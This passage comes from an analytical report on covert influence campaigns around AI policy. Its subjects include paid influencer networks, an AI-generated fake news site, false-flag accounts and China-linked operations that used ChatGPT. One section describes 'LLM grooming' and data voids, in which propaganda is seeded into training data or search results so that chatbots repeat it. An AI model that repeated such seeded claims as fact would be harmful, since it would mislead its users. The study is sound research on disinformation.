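The evidence about another agency, Urban Legend, is much stronger because it comes from the links in the posts and does not depend on similar wording. Two former Trump administration staffers started the firm in 2020, according to WIRED. In November 2026 Philip Dowdell published a study of its work, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*

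Urban Legend pays creators per click or other action, so it has to know which creator sent each reader. A creator posts a shortened link, which usually goes first to an address at mycreator.studio that contains a code for the creator and the campaign. That address then forwards the reader to the promoted article, so quickly that the reader is unlikely to notice. But anyone who follows the link one step at a time can see the mycreator.studio address. Dowdell looked for X posts whose links passed through mycreator.studio and found more than 8,000.

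Separate pieces of evidence connect the address to Urban Legend, and together they are enough to treat the firm's role as documented. In 2022 *WIRED* identified another domain that the firm used, and links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One creator who used these links confirmed to *WIRED* that they had a contract with Urban Legend. Dowdell also found that many of the newer links led to web addresses that listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. Any that listed another source also listed Urban Legend. The influencer Kaya Jones, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, posted "Wanna be a paid influencer?" with a referral link to the firm's website.

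It is slightly less certain that any particular influencer received money. Dowdell found the firm's terms in an archived copy of its web application from December 2023, under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. A creator whose link nobody clicked might have earned nothing, and the terms could have changed since, so Dowdell is right to say only that the influencers were "likely" paid. Urban Legend declined to comment.

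Paying creators by results also encourages them to write, in their own words, whatever will attract the most clicks. An investigator who looked only for repeated phrases, as Johnston did with the AI OVERWATCH posts, could miss such a campaign.

More than 80 influencers on X took part in at least two dozen campaigns about AI over more than a year. The last campaign ended on 10 November 2026. Each promoted a different web page. The most common pages either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and insufficiently aligned with the Trump administration, or supported the administration's position on China and AI chips, including Nvidia's sales there. Most of the others opposed regulation or defended the industry in some other way.

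Some of the promoted articles were probably bought too. Trending Politics, a conservative news site, had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News sells advertisements in the form of articles, which it calls "native editorial advertisements". It published an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's chip sales to China, and someone created the first Urban Legend link to it within two and a half hours, which suggests that they had planned the promotion in advance. A site called Lyceum opened in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial it published in its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign. Its other editorials from the same account appeared to be largely AI-generated, much like the output of The Wire by Acutus. None of the three sites responded to Dowdell. A reader who clicked through to check an influencer's post could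 therefore have landed on an article paid for by the same sponsor.

Dowdell is much less certain about who the clients were:

| Possible client | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named the group | Known, for that campaign |
| Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Sacks | Campaigns promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel | Inferred |
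| Nvidia | Campaigns promoted its letter on open-weight AI, an interview with Huang and its chip sales to China | Inferred |

The inference about Nvidia is the weakest. The campaigns served both the company's interests and the administration's, so any ally of either could have paid for them. The headline of Dowdell's article implicates Nvidia more strongly than his evidence justifies. The link to Innovation Council Action is a little more specific, although the people running a website that had published Schachtel's articles might also have wanted to promote them.

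Most of Urban Legend's campaigns have nothing to do with AI. The earlier clients that *WIRED* named were a credit union association, an Alzheimer's advocacy group and the Democratic Association of Secretaries of State. The firm sometimes runs conflicting campaigns. It promoted Build American AI, which OpenAI's president indirectly funds, and also promoted attacks on OpenAI. Urban Legend therefore seems to sell influencer campaigns to many customers, and there is no reason to think that a single AI company directs it.

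Three of the AI articles it promoted were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures. Their sponsor is unknown. If an AI safety group paid for them without telling readers, it deserves the same criticism as Build American AI.

### The prison claim about SB 1047

People can also spread a misleading claim widely under their own names. In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow safety plans. That June the startup investor Y Combinator published a letter against the bill, and more than a hundred startups signed it. They warned that software developers could go to jail merely for failing to anticipate how someone might misuse their work. Other opponents repeated the warning, and it became one of the best-known objections to the bill.

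The warning had some basis in the bill's text, which at the time required developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied with its safety requirements. Perjury can lead to prison in California, but only if a person deliberately states something they know to be false. A developer might have committed perjury by lying to the state about its tests, but not by failing to foresee a misuse after testing a model honestly.

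Wiener made this argument in a July open letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, and called the prison claim false. Opponents replied that the bill's standards were vague and the science of testing AI models was immature, so a founder could sign a statement in good faith and later face a prosecutor who disagreed. That is a reasonable complaint about the drafting, but it is much narrower than the claim in Y Combinator's letter, which did not mention that a developer had to have lied.

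After legislators removed the perjury provision in August, opponents could say they had found a real problem, while supporters could say any basis the claim had was gone. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September for other reasons, mainly that it singled out large models without considering how risky their uses were.

This was narrative seeding, because a few prominent investors made a claim that many others then repeated as fact. On the available evidence, though, it was not an influence operation, because the investors signed their names and anyone could see that they had money in AI companies. Legislators could discount the claim accordingly or check it against the bill.

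### What AI safety groups pay creators

AI safety groups pay influencers too. Their donors spent most of the past decade trying to persuade elite institutions, and many groups now want to reach the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes several of these payment arrangements.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about human extinction from AI, pays for videos on popular YouTube channels. The videos on its own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration in 2025 drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. One of the sponsored videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". ControlAI has not disclosed what it pays, so nobody can compare its prices with SM4's.

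The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that also warns about extinction, has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme. The programme's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, enough for twenty videos at the rate SM4 offered. The Frame Fellowship supports experienced creators for eight weeks and requires 60% of their posts in that time to be about AI's effects on society. The dozen or so fellows can choose a subject such as jobs and need not discuss extinction. Janet Oganah, for instance, talks mainly about work to a TikTok audience that is about 70% women.

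FLI spends far more on ordinary advertising. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that FLI was spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertisements in North Carolina. This is open advertising because FLI announced the campaign under its own name, even if viewers may find it alarming or one-sided.

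The creator deals are harder to judge. ControlAI is open about its sponsorships, and Hank Green, who presents SciShow, acknowledged the paid episode. Green also said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he had interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel without a sponsor. A sponsor that wanted a covert spokesman would be unlikely to want him to say these things. On this evidence, ControlAI's deal with SciShow was ordinary sponsorship.

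A sponsor's openness with a newspaper doesn't help viewers who never read it. The same objection applied to OpenAI's state filing about its child-safety coalition. Viewers can take the payment into account only if each video names the sponsor. This is simple for a one-off sponsorship, where the creator can thank ControlAI at the start. It is harder for a grant or fellowship, because the money doesn't pay for any particular post and the creator may sincerely feel that the opinions are her own. Madson may also have sincerely believed in American AI. But she told her followers that her post was an advertisement, so a Frame fellow who doesn't tell hers about the 60% rule gives them less information than Madson did.

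## Fake reporters, fake activists and forged signatures

The influencers in these campaigns were real people who posted under their own names. An operator can also invent a person or impersonate a real one.

Different fake identities give an operator different advantages. A fake journalist can question people who would never talk to a rival's public relations firm, and readers take a news article more seriously than a press release. Someone posing as an ordinary citizen who dislikes AI safety groups makes the opposition to those groups look larger, and can be cruder than an organisation with a reputation to protect. Someone posing as an extremist member of the target group can do the most damage, because the real members then have to answer for threats that none of them made. It is also hard to prove that such an extremist is fake, since most movements attract a few people who say alarming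 things.

### The Wire by Acutus

The Wire by Acutus went online on 29 December 2025. It promised "expert-sourced journalism" but had no bylines, no named editors and no indication of who owned it. It had published 94 articles, almost six a week, by the time Johnston exposed it on 24 April 2026.

"Michael Chen" emailed Encode's Nathan Calvin about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of the planned article, as if the conclusion had been reached before the interview, and offered only a written Q&A. Two months earlier, Chen had contacted PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, he wanted a response to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". After an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Acutus quickly condemned PauseAI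 and accused AI safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism".

Acutus quoted Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, in an article on skills-based hiring, eight days before a bill on that subject went to the floor of the House. Fuller seems to have noticed nothing wrong. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with Acutus, which he took to be the work of independent journalists. He may well have agreed with the article, but he gave it a Harvard professor's authority without knowing that his interviewer was probably software.

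Johnston reconstructed how the site worked from the code that loaded in every visitor's browser, which included the private editing interface, and from the full database of stories and their editing records, which anyone could open. By his account, an operator first filled in a form with background information for the AI and questions for its "interviewer" to ask. The software collected written answers, extracted quotations from research notes and drafted the article when the operator pressed a button. An AI reviewer then checked the draft's style, quotations, sources and facts, and proposed corrections that the operator apparently accepted or rejected.

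Johnston also ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a tool that detects machine-written text. It classified 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human-written. Such tools make mistakes, but the database supports the result, since some of its records kept a passage's earlier wording under the label "aiOriginalText".

The operators put little work into checking the drafts. The median time between resolving the first and last corrections was 44 seconds, and the article went out about 10 seconds later. These timestamps don't show how long anyone had spent reading beforehand, but 42 of the 94 articles were published with the AI reviewer's overall verdict still at "needs_revision", which makes careful editing unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* goes too far in calling the process "fully automated",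 since somebody seems to have chosen the topics and pressed the buttons.

Several articles quoted unnamed Republican Senate staffers or strategists, some of them "close to Senate leadership", whose opinions suited whichever interest the article favoured. Johnston suspects that somebody put these quotations into the drafting tool by hand. They could have come from real conversations, but readers had no way to check.

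The article about the broadcaster John Sherman shows how such a site can do harm even if hardly anyone reads it. Sherman had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. That was reckless, and any reporter could fairly have covered it. Acutus also named each of the video clients it said it had contacted about his remarks. None agreed to comment, but according to Acutus one "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advises Sherman's nonprofit, complaining that she "did not denounce the calls for violence". If Acutus really sent those messages to his clients, they put pressure on Sherman's income before the article was published.

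### Who used the site

Only four posts on X linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus Public Affairs, wrote one of them and reposted another. That alone would mean little, but the site's content also matched his firm's business. Hynes works in New Hampshire, and Acutus published a surprising amount about New Hampshire and Maine. In January it attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law restricting them. The drug makers' trade group, PhRMA, had lobbied for that law and was a client of Novus. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal source log listed "PhRMA statements". Another article quoted Hynes as an outside voice praising the New Hampshire governor's housing policy.

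Johnston judged that more than a third of the articles read like paid advocacy for a particular interest. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) makes a much broader claim, that almost all of them supported issues and companies that Novus represents. Even Johnston's lower figure makes it likely that Novus ran the site or supplied much of its material. Nobody has produced an ownership record or a contract, so Novus's role is "indicated" and not documented.

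Only about 15% of the site's articles, roughly 14, covered AI policy. They disparaged Anthropic, criticised both Democratic and Republican states for regulating AI, and blamed journalists and grassroots organisers for violence against OpenAI. People around the super PAC Leading the Future were making similar arguments. The business link to them is Targeted Victory, which is third on Novus's client list and whose co-founder, Zac Moffatt, runs the super PAC.

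In its statement on X, as quoted by Obsolete, Leading the Future doesn't name the vendor it blamed and dismissed, or explain what the vendor used Acutus for. The vendor probably wasn't Targeted Victory, since Leading the Future would then have been dismissing its own leader's firm. Leading the Future also calls Acutus a "platform" in the statement, which suggests that several customers could use it. This would explain why articles about AI shared a site with articles about drug prices, cinemas and Senate races.

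Leading the Future's claim that it didn't know is plausible. A super PAC with $125 million had little to gain from 14 articles that almost nobody shared, and a contractor told to get favourable coverage could have chosen the cheapest method without telling anyone. But Leading the Future would have issued the same denial if it had known. Other accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Obsolete writes that Johnston caught Build American AI paying the contractor, and PauseAI writes that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI, but Johnston's article established neither. Acutus had published nothing new by August 2026.

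Disguising political messages as news is common in American politics. In *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands*, Tharp (2026) found that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and its dark-money affiliate had spent more than $1.3 million in 90 days on Facebook advertisements that attacked Democrats through pages posing as news outlets. Groups on the Democratic side use the tactic too. Unlike readers of Acutus, however, suspicious readers of those pages could find the sponsor, because Facebook requires political advertisers to disclose who paid for their advertisements.

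### Propaganda written for chatbots

Software can easily write a hundred articles, but people still have to find them. CopyCop, a Russian network of sites with AI-generated articles, relies on human helpers to bring in readers. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, found that the network had shifted its focus to that year's American elections. Recorded Future (2025) later reported that CopyCop's stories regularly reached large numbers of real users when pro-Russian influencers promoted them. Acutus had no comparable network of promoters. A chatbot could partly make up for that, because it may find and repeat an article that no person has shared.

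Acutus's invitation to AI crawlers and two other files on the site suggest that the operators had this in mind. One file was part of an old system for connecting websites to ChatGPT. The other, llms.txt, described the site to language models as "independent journalism" with a "strict zero-hallucination editorial standard". "Hallucination" is the usual word for facts invented by a language model, so a newsroom of human reporters would have had no reason to promise this.

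The files are only weak evidence of a plan to manipulate chatbots. Many honest businesses add similar files to get chatbots to mention them, and some website builders may create such files automatically.

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers through training data or web search. Developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, so an operator can publish a claim on thousands of pages and hope that the next model learns it. This is slow, and developers filter out a lot of repetitive or low-quality text. Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks a question and base the answer on the pages they find. A single article may then be enough if hardly anyone else has written about the subject, a gap that researchers call a "data void".

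The best-known suspected attempt to feed propaganda to large language models (LLMs) is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to read and attract few human visitors, the nonprofit suspected that they were meant for AI models and called the practice "LLM grooming".

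In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. The figure alarmed many people, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary answers about Russia contain propaganda, because NewsGuard asked only about claims it knew the network had promoted. Some questions presented the false claim as fact, and others were written as if by a user who wanted help spreading it. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits when they worry about unreliable sources.

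Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, reported much lower figures. They asked four popular chatbots questions about Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often while casting doubt on it. The references came mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers therefore attributed them to data voids, and found little sign that the network had manipulated the models.

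Their explanation seems better because it also accounts for much of what NewsGuard saw. Usually only propagandists write about an obscure false claim, at least until a fact-checker notices it. The explanation isn't entirely reassuring, however, since an operator who understands data voids can look for them. AI companies have also replaced the models in both tests, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about chatbots in late 2026.

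Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that sites of unknown origin were targeting important House races and that ChatGPT was using them in its answers. Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so a company's choices about which pages to trust make a difference. Congressional races are data voids because many districts have few local reporters left.

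Acutus published 94 articles, far fewer than the Pravda network and too few to have shifted a model's training data. But it covered subjects that had little other coverage, such as Sherman's business clients. A chatbot searching the web for one of these subjects might have found an Acutus article near the top of a short list of results and presented it as a news report. Johnston did not report any case of this happening.

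### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

In June 2026, Taylor Lorenz, in her newsletter *User Mag*, and Johnston's Midas Project reported links between a group of anonymous X accounts and people around Leading the Future. Two of the accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", claimed to be on opposite sides of the argument over AI.

According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the accounts that mocked critics of the AI industry used pictures of people with Down syndrome as punchlines and made personal attacks on lawmakers and advocates who wanted stronger oversight of AI. An organisation that posted such things under its own name would have had to apologise quickly.

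The John Doomer account portrayed a frightened and violent opponent of AI. It posted the rifle picture in response to a warning about AI. Another post compared Altman to a caterpillar that "murders insects" and wears their body parts as armour. The account called people who support AI "organic drone[s]" and predicted an AI apocalypse within 12 months. It also boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies' headquarters to sabotage data centre cooling systems.

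The rifle picture appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman, so it can't have been a reaction to that attack. But the attacks on Altman's property made such posts far more useful to the AI industry's allies. Several people associated with Leading the Future blamed the violence on inflammatory talk from critics of AI, and John Doomer's posts were the sort of talk they meant. A journalist or legislative aide who saw the account could have taken it as proof that the AI safety movement tolerates threats. Real advocates would then have had to condemn a person who might not exist, which would have spread his words further.

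Whether this was a false flag depends partly on what the author wanted readers to believe. The name and the dryer lint sound like parody, which works only if readers recognize it. Somebody who dislikes doomers could have run the account as a joke for friends. But a picture of a rifle isn't obviously funny, and people can see a post without seeing the profile that would explain the joke. Even as satire, the account was reckless at a time when people were attacking the home of the man it described.

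Some headlines overstate the evidence about who ran the accounts. The Tech Oversight Project says that almost everyone who spread the content was affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, and it names the PAC's Josh Vlasto and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. If that is true, the accounts had a very small, well-connected audience, which is suspicious. But people often share anonymous jokes about their opponents, so sharing the posts doesn't show that any of these people wrote them or knew who did.

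The accusation also grew as others repeated it. The Tech Oversight Project's article says in one place that the accounts were "tied to people connected to" Leading the Future, and in another that Leading the Future funded them. Obsolete says that Lorenz and Johnston connected the accounts to Build American AI. A person who works for a super PAC may run a nasty account in their spare time, without pay or instructions. Neither The Tech Oversight Project nor Obsolete cites a payment or an admission, or quotes a response from Build American AI to this particular accusation. Someone in Leading the Future's circle may well have been involved, but it remains only alleged that the super PAC paid for false-flag threats.

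Johnston has made similar accusations about other accounts. He lists Doomer Daylight, an anonymous X account, among the voices linked to Leading the Future that were making the same arguments as Acutus. He says the anonymous account that he believes singled him out used AI-generated posts to imitate grassroots anger. That claim especially needs independent confirmation, because he is both the investigator and the alleged victim.

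Bots have also helped spread this side's messages. According to Obsolete, Johnston documented pornographic bot accounts named Melanie boosting posts affiliated with organisations that Leading the Future backs. Anyone can buy this kind of promotion, including a contractor who wants to impress a client with high numbers. Spam accounts also share unrelated posts to look more like real users. The bots are therefore good evidence that some of the apparent popularity was false, but it is hard to tell from them who arranged it.

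### The 2023 pause letter

AI safety groups had already encountered a crude form of impersonation in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Genuine signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute let people sign through an online form and published some names without checking them first.

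The list soon included Altman, whose company the letter was largely about, and China's president, Xi Jinping. It also included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wrote on Twitter that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute removed false names and stopped displaying new signatures until it could catch up on checking them.

The false signatures were almost certainly pranks. *The Verge* described them as jokes at the time, and no evidence of an organiser has emerged. Nobody would have believed for long that Xi had signed. Somebody who seriously wanted to discredit the letter would have done better to add a few dozen plausible but invented professors and reveal the deception a week later.

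The pranks still did some harm. Several early news reports gave part of their limited space to the fake signatures, and critics could use the fakes to suggest that the genuine signatures were unreliable too. The pranks were possible only because the institute had published names before checking them. Emailing each signatory's work address before publication would have caught most of the false names, but it would have made the start slower and less impressive.

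## Operations linked to foreign states

Governments and their contractors also run fake personas online, usually in large numbers and with little effort put into each one. On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that had produced posts about American technology policy. It named the groups "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs". According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), this was apparently the first time OpenAI had seen a China-linked operation use its models to interfere in the debate over data centres.

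### Data Center Bandwagon

The operators prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English and Chinese. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so they used VPNs. OpenAI believes they belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. It did not name the company.

The campaign drew on a true story. The Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's reporting about prices in capacity auctions, in which power grid operators pay power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. Households end up bearing much of the cost. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* identifies the auction as one held by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. The price reached its cap of $333.44 per megawatt-day, and PJM still did not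 secure as much capacity as it wanted. The Chinese operators told ChatGPT to present AI as the source of the new demand and ordinary families as the people who would pay. Fake accounts posing as Americans then posted the comic strips on X beside links to genuine news articles.

The pages behind those links supported much of what the posts said, so a fact-checker would have had little to correct. Some of the hashtags were clumsy, though. Few people would search for #capacityauction, and #datacentersuccess sounds like praise for the industry.

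The operators' most detailed personas were Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and were unrelated to data centres. Using these personas, they wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer to talk about the failures of American policy. They also asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The data centre work seems to have been one of several jobs, as one would expect of a contractor.

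The best evidence of the operators' aims came from their own work reports, which they used ChatGPT to write or polish. Investigators usually have to infer a campaign's aims from its posts. These operators wrote that they wanted to build credible, long-lasting accounts and anticipate platforms' attempts to remove them. A report about Facebook recommended believable everyday personas, paid advertisements alongside ordinary posts, backup accounts, and having the accounts interact with one another so that their posts looked popular.

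The posts about data centres fell short of these plans. Most of the accounts that an outside researcher later found had posted only two or three times before X suspended them. A contractor also has reason to make its work sound sophisticated in a report that a manager or client may read, so the reports are better evidence of the operators' intentions than of their abilities.

### Tech and Tariffs

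The second group produced short comments and cartoons that accused the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology and set the rules for it. AI was one of several industries they mentioned, along with rare earths and 5G. The operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. Axios describes one cartoon in which Trump swings a mallet labelled "Tech Dominance" at a wall labelled "Global Future". Other posts were in Italian, Japanese and, for readers in Taiwan, Traditional Chinese.

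One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments, and asked for material that would benefit China. Other requests used the vocabulary of China's public security system, including requests for assessments of how the public might react to protests or to incidents involving the police. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were probably serving the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

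This group also appears to be connected to a campaign against OpenAI itself. From late 2025, a set of accounts on X posted variations of a story that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI says the story was entirely false. As far as OpenAI could tell, ChatGPT had not written any of the posts, so the company relied on the accounts' behaviour on X to link them to Tech and Tariffs.

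It found two main links between the accounts that told the data-theft story and the Tech and Tariffs operation. Accounts that told the data-theft story reposted a claim ChatGPT had written for the Tech and Tariffs operators about American intelligence agencies hacking mobile networks. Accounts from both sets also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. The reposting is weak evidence by itself, because spam accounts share all sorts of things. The shared quotation is better evidence, because every account that quoted the post appeared to be fake, and two unrelated groups would have been unlikely to choose it by chance. Together these links are enough for a grade of "indicated".

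OpenAI was more cautious about a third link. One account had posted images of the Philippine president that had also appeared in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI acknowledged that the shared images could not establish a connection between the two.

OpenAI compared itself to three rare earth companies to explain why anyone would attack it this way. In 2022 a pro-Chinese network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company, over a processing plant it planned to build in Texas. The network then attacked a Canadian and an American company that were also expanding production outside China. Chinese planners had recently made rare earths a national priority, and in October 2025 they gave AI a similar status. The comparison suggests a reasonable motive, but a contractor's staff could have written the data-theft posts without any such strategy in mind.

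### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated Tech and Tariffs as Category One on the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations in six categories by how far their content spreads beyond their own accounts. Ben Nimmo, who now leads threat investigations at OpenAI, devised the scale before he joined the company.

Nimmo (2020) argued in *The Breakout Scale* that investigators can't measure changes of opinion while an operation is under way, and often don't know what its operators want. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies at the same place in Houston and told one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing whether the agency wanted a crowd, a fight or just photographs, investigators can't tell whether it succeeded. But a message has to reach people before it can persuade them,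 and investigators can observe it moving from one community to another.

| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | 15,000 tweets that accused Polish protesters of astroturfing and died out within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the starting community | A pro-Chinese spam network on three platforms whose accounts reacted only to one another |
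| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream news media | Russian accounts' tweets in a *Los Angeles Times* article |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which the party's chair resigned |

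Tech and Tariffs fits the first category because OpenAI found its posts only on X, where most got little or no response. OpenAI found no genuine account with a large following that repeated the data-theft story.

OpenAI's report gives no separate rating for Data Center Bandwagon. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns "a 1 and 2", without saying which was which. Category Two would suit Data Center Bandwagon, because its operators posted on several platforms and their content didn't catch on. An operation can move up or down the scale over time, so one rated low in June could have rated higher by August.

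### X's 200 accounts

On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Around 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about AI and energy "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate". Deseret News (2026) quoted X's statement that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity rules. X did not name the operators, describe its evidence that they were Chinese, say how many people had seen the posts or explain what the other accounts had been doing.

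OpenAI had probably already reported much of the activity that X described. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, a hashtag he had noticed in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts that had received no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, as TNW reports. He considered the posts "very, very clearly connected" to the campaign that OpenAI had exposed, and TechSpot noted that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's report. However, Linvill's 59 accounts are less than a third of the 200, and his search would have missed any that never used the hashtag.

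X's announcement about the campaign got 3.2 million views, so it reached far more people than the campaign did. Some of the coverage made the campaign sound much more successful than it was. Walker (2026) reported for Axios that "organic opposition to data centers is very real", but her headline, *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, somewhat obscures this.

Outsiders used to be able to check such announcements properly, because Twitter, as X was then called, gave researchers the posts from networks it removed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta recalls analysing six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the 2022 midterm elections. They had produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. DiResta has a personal interest in defending this kind of work, because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which she says closed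 under political pressure. But she is right that X's numbers mean little without the data. The 200 accounts could have been a dedicated campaign against data centres or part of a huge spam operation that made a few stray posts on the subject.

### What the companies stood to gain

OpenAI depends on data centres, as do the AI businesses of X's owner, Elon Musk, so OpenAI and X both had a reason to want the public to blame China for the opposition. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

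OpenAI's main finding went against that interest. It reported that almost nobody had responded to the Chinese posts, whereas evidence that they had fooled thousands of Americans would have helped it discredit its opponents. Nimmo told journalists, "The debate existed already." Linvill's search independently supports the finding that the posts had no audience. X deserves less credit, because it published a very large number without the figures needed to put it in proportion.

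OpenAI could still benefit from reporting a failed campaign. It called data centres "a foundation of US technological leadership" and described the posts as a test of messages against data centres. This makes a few ignored cartoons sound like part of a strategic contest. Allies of the industry could then cite the report without mentioning its main finding. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, called the report a "blockbuster" and described China as an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate, although OpenAI had found the opposite.

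Outsiders also can't check all of OpenAI's evidence. Linvill's archive shows that the fake accounts existed, but the evidence for who ran them is mostly prompts and work reports that only OpenAI has seen, so their Chinese origin is "indicated". OpenAI did not claim that the Chinese government ordered the posts. Even if the contractor did work for provincial governments, nothing published shows that any of those governments asked for cartoons about American electricity bills.

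### The House committee's letter

Republicans in Congress had begun asking about foreign influence before OpenAI published anything. On 4 June 2026 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two subcommittee chairs wrote to the director of the FBI and to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. They asked for a briefing by 18 June on how the administration was investigating foreign campaigns against American AI and data centres. They named China, Russia and Iran, according to Walker.

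In *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, Portuondo (2026) reported that the committee's Republicans claimed "strong evidence" of campaigns linked to China. Their evidence included reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the crypto industry, and from Power The Future, a right-leaning group. The reports described funding relationships and similar messages, but did not establish that any foreign government had coordinated with a particular American campaign. Asked that day whether he worried that China was funding the opposition, President Trump replied, "No, I'm not worried about it." Food & Water Watch, which campaigns to pause data centre construction, called the letter's claims "disingenuous attacks".

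The request was reasonable, because Congress should want to know whether a foreign government is secretly paying American activists, and a classified briefing might contain evidence that the public reports lacked. But Guthrie also said that Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign", which presumed that such a campaign had already been shown to exist. In July another Republican, Lance Gooden of Texas, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign interference in AI policy more generally. His office said the letter cited "foreign-linked nonprofits" as well as state propaganda. Others have also accused AI safety groups of having foreign links.

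Accusations like these can harm people more than the fake accounts did. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, was leading a plan for a giant data centre in Utah. After local opposition grew, he claimed to have found two "cells" in the state that were working for the Chinese government, and named current and former staff of both. One was a consultancy for Democratic candidates, and the other was a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah. Both denied the accusation. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story, reported that the nonprofit's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, much the same as in earlier years. That is hard to reconcile with the millions of dollars that, according to the group, O'Leary said it had received, though it doesn't rule out a small foreign donation. O'Leary did not respond to NPR's questions.

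### Praise for DeepSeek

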